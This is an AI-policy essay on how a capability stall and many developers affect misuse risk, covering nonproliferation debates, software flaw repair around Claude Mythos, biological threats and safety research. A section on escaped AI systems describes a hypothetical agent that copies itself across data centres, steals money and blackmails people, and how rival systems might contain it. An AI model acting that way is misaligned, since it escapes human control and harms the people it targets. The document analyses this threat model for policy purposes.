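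Hendrycks and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which technologies to restrict. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread widely. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, whether to restrict it is debatable. If it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic, governments should limit its spread. They put AI that can design biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure in this last group. To keep it from terrorists and small hostile states, they would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and have AI companies detect and block malicious users.

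Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that the threat is real but doubts that restrictions can last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. Frontier systems stay expensive, so governments can watch the few who build them. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, gets cheaper every year after it first appears. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly objects to the nuclear comparison because computing power, AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, is much harder to keep from people.

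In a 2026 follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments would have to keep expanding the restrictions to enforce them, first to open-weight models, then to paid access to closed ones, and perhaps to which research people may publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

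Toner suggests building defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. A modest delay in releasing weights lengthens the buffer, and so does an earlier forecast of what the next models will be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a necessary complement to restrictions on AI itself.

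During a stall, defenders could concentrate on existing dangerous capabilities, since no new ones would appear. But the buffer for the first new capability after scaling resumes could be unusually short, because many more developers would be ready to copy it.

### The average, the best and the worst

Fogelson and colleagues point out that the effect of dispersal depends on which developers decide the outcome. If many well-behaved systems together can contain a few bad ones, the average developer matters. If one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the worst developer matters. In other cases, one very good developer can protect everyone.

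Suppose each developer's carefulness is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The table shows what to expect as more developers join.

| Developers | Worst | Average | Best | Typical error in predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Adding developers widens the range of how careful they are at both ends. It doesn't raise the average, but it makes the average more predictable, so there is less risk that all of them turn out to be reckless than if there were only three. This assumes that newcomers are as careful as existing developers and that competition doesn't make everyone less careful, though most race models predict that it would.

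The outcome depends on the average developer when harms add up, as with fraud, faulty products and everyday accidents. Each careless developer does some damage, but none can ruin everyone. The outcome depends on the best developer when others can copy a success. If one laboratory finds a cheap way to make AI systems honest and publishes it, the others benefit, and a bigger field is more likely to produce such a discovery. The outcome depends on the worst developer when one failure can't be contained, as with an engineered pandemic.

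A coup doesn't fit any of the three. The danger depends on how much more powerful the strongest actor is than the rest, so twelve equally powerful would-be dictators may be less dangerous than one with no rivals.

### Software

Once AI capability reaches a ceiling, defenders no longer have better models than attackers, though they may still have the chips to run more copies. Pilz and colleagues therefore think the balance between attack and defence may be particularly decisive at that point. How well defenders fare depends largely on how much extra effort helps them.

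In software, having more computing power than the attacker can help a defender a great deal. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that the stalled model can find, and an attacker's search has a 20% chance of finding each one. With no defence, the attacker finds about 20. A defender who runs the same model with ten times as much computing power misses only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%, of the flaws. If the defender repairs the rest before the attacker searches, the attacker finds about two on average. This is still dangerous because one flaw may be enough, and the attacker has an 89% chance of finding at least one. With thirty times the attacker's computing power, the defender reduces that chance to about 2%.

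Defenders lose the advantage of a better model in a stall, but they can still win because the supply of flaws is limited. While the frontier moves, each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed. Once it stops, defenders can eventually find every flaw that the best model can detect in an existing program. New programs will have new flaws, but their developers can search for them before release.

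History offers some support for this hopeful view. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding certain kinds of software flaw. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders know their own systems and can test them from the inside. The change still did some damage, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

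But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. If the program's owners repair only 6% of the flaws the defender in the example finds, the attacker still finds about 19 of the original 20. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this problem, which they call patch lag, to be worst in power and water systems. Some of these can't stop running for an update, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Attackers could, for instance, switch many digital thermostats on and off until the surges burned out electrical transformers, which can take years to replace.

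### The release of Claude Mythos

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a practical test of the adaptation buffer. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the restriction was justified because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to prepare.

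Anthropic gave access to its Claude Mythos preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company later invited about 150 more. These were in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

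Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Verifying them, telling the right people and writing repairs had become the slow part. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects, and only 97 had been confirmed as repaired. At 97 repairs in the first 45 days, clearing the list would take about two years. The real pace was probably faster, since many of the reports were recent, but volunteers maintain a lot of this software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

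Well-staffed teams did much better. Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to the technology site devtake. The gap between Firefox and the volunteer projects suggests that the number of defenders with a good model mattered less than the number of engineers who could fix what it found.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for anyone to check its figures. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping Mythos private delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped. However, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills, and Anthropic was cautious mainly because Mythos could do both by itself. The complaint about secrecy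 is harder to answer. Garrity (2026), who follows the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic published a list of its disclosures on 22 May and then did not update it until the project was almost five months old.

By then the buffer was nearly over, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos about five months after the announcement. Developers could repair a browser in that time, but a water company would need far longer to modernise. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grids also need help, and most have no team to use such a model.

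Restricted access at least let Anthropic loosen control in stages. By September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, anyone could use a newer version, Claude Fable 5.1, which refuses risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another model. Vetted defenders could use the same model with fewer limits under the name Mythos 5.1. A developer that publishes its weights can't hold the public to stricter limits than vetted users, because anyone with the files can remove the safeguards.

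A crowded field endangers software security at first, when new attacks spread faster than repairs. The danger falls if defenders have years to work through a fixed set of flaws. The exception is old infrastructure, where the amount of harm may still depend on the worst actor with access.

### Biology

More copies of a model are much less useful against an engineered disease. The copies can propose many vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver one while the disease spreads by itself. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxin designed with a protein-prediction model, for which even a considerably better model might not find a cure.

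Some dangerous biological tools also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training the first version of AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Neither a stall among large general models nor restrictions on the few companies at the frontier would stop people from improving specialised tools like this.

The main disagreement is about what prevents biological attacks today. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is largely a lack of expertise, which AI could supply. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with a capable AI adviser. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information about biological weapons is already easy to find, and that an attacker also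 needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Aum's history fits the second view fairly well. The cult had money, trained scientists and a rough idea of what to do. Before it turned to sarin, it tried to use anthrax and failed. An AI that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong provides some of the practical skill that Aum lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems without safeguards already outscore experts on several virology tests. These are written tests, so the results show that the missing knowledge is becoming available but not that a novice could use it in a laboratory.

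Both sides support some of the same defences. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse orders for sequences from known pathogens, and governments can track dangerous materials. These checks work whether the attacker learned from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic.

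Such projects take years, so a stall would be much more useful here than a five-month buffer. But the threat would keep growing while governments prepared, because training would get cheaper and a single release of weights could give everyone the capability on the same day.

That makes the number of developers a poor measure of biological risk. Three developers who publish everything expose the world to more potential attackers than twelve who keep their weights private and check their customers. Still, a bigger field makes it more likely that somebody will publish. Biological risk is the clearest case in which the worst actor determines the outcome and dispersal is dangerous, because one attack could be catastrophic and defence is slow.

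### AI systems that escape control

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that someone could deliberately release an AI agent with instructions to survive and spread. An early attempt called ChaosGPT did no harm because the model behind it was weak. A more capable agent could copy itself to other data centres, steal money as North Korea's hackers do, and blackmail people who got in its way. They think one powerful system might be enough to cause a permanent loss of control.

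The safety of a crowded field depends mainly on how an escaped system compares with its opponents. During a stall, it would be no more capable than the systems working for banks, governments and cloud providers, and it would have to steal computing power from its opponents. Many well-behaved systems could then find it and shut it down, so in this hopeful case average behaviour matters. A system built after scaling resumed might be far ahead of everything around it. A dozen copies of the old frontier model might then offer little protection, and having a dozen developers would have made such a release more likely.

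Having many developers also protects people less if their models resemble each other, which distillation makes more likely. Suppose nine of twelve developers had trained their models on answers from the same model. A hidden fault in that model could appear in all nine of theirs, leaving about four independent checks instead of twelve. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on a few models, but a long stall could produce many companies and still leave the world with that problem.

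Even careful leaders may have trouble using their best systems for defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that if a model is hard to control, it is also hard to trust with guarding a network. If the leaders hold such a model back, a less careful follower may eventually build and release an equivalent.

### What the extra years are worth

A stall gives safety researchers a target that stands still. Fogelson and colleagues describe the expected harm from misaligned AI as

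*H* = ε*r*<sup>*t*</sup>,

where ε is the share of occasions on which a model misbehaves, *r* is the yearly growth in the damage each incident can do, and *t* is the number of years. Suppose that damage doubles every year as models become more capable, while research cuts the rate of misbehaviour by 30% a year. The expected harm still grows 1.4-fold a year and is more than five times higher after five years. If capability stalls, the damage per incident stops growing, and the same research reduces the expected harm to 17% of its starting level.

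More people could do this research in a crowded field. Universities with open-weight models at the old frontier could examine and retrain them, which they can't do with today's closed models. They could also check each other's results on a model that wouldn't be out of date before they finished.

How much of that work remains useful depends on what restarts progress. Most of it should still apply if the next system is a slightly better language model, but researchers may have to start over if it uses an entirely different method. Hendrycks and colleagues add that controlling AI systems that design their own successors would require continuing research, because each generation may bring new problems and researchers can't safely rehearse the later stages. By their reasoning, even ten years of study beforehand could leave people unprepared for problems that emerge within months of the process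 starting.

Time also helps only if people use it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and many private organisations to work together, whereas restricting a handful of companies takes one order from the executive. A stall would not fix that, and it might remove the urgency. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, large companies were repairing flaws that had been in their software for years. The same effort seems unlikely in the fourth year of a plateau, when nothing alarming has happened for some time.

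The early years of a stall would therefore probably help safety the most, because researchers would make the easier discoveries first and few followers would have caught up yet. Pilz and colleagues similarly expect deliberate pauses to work only while few actors can build the dangerous system. With each further year, safety research would probably yield a little less, and more developers would be able to ignore its results.
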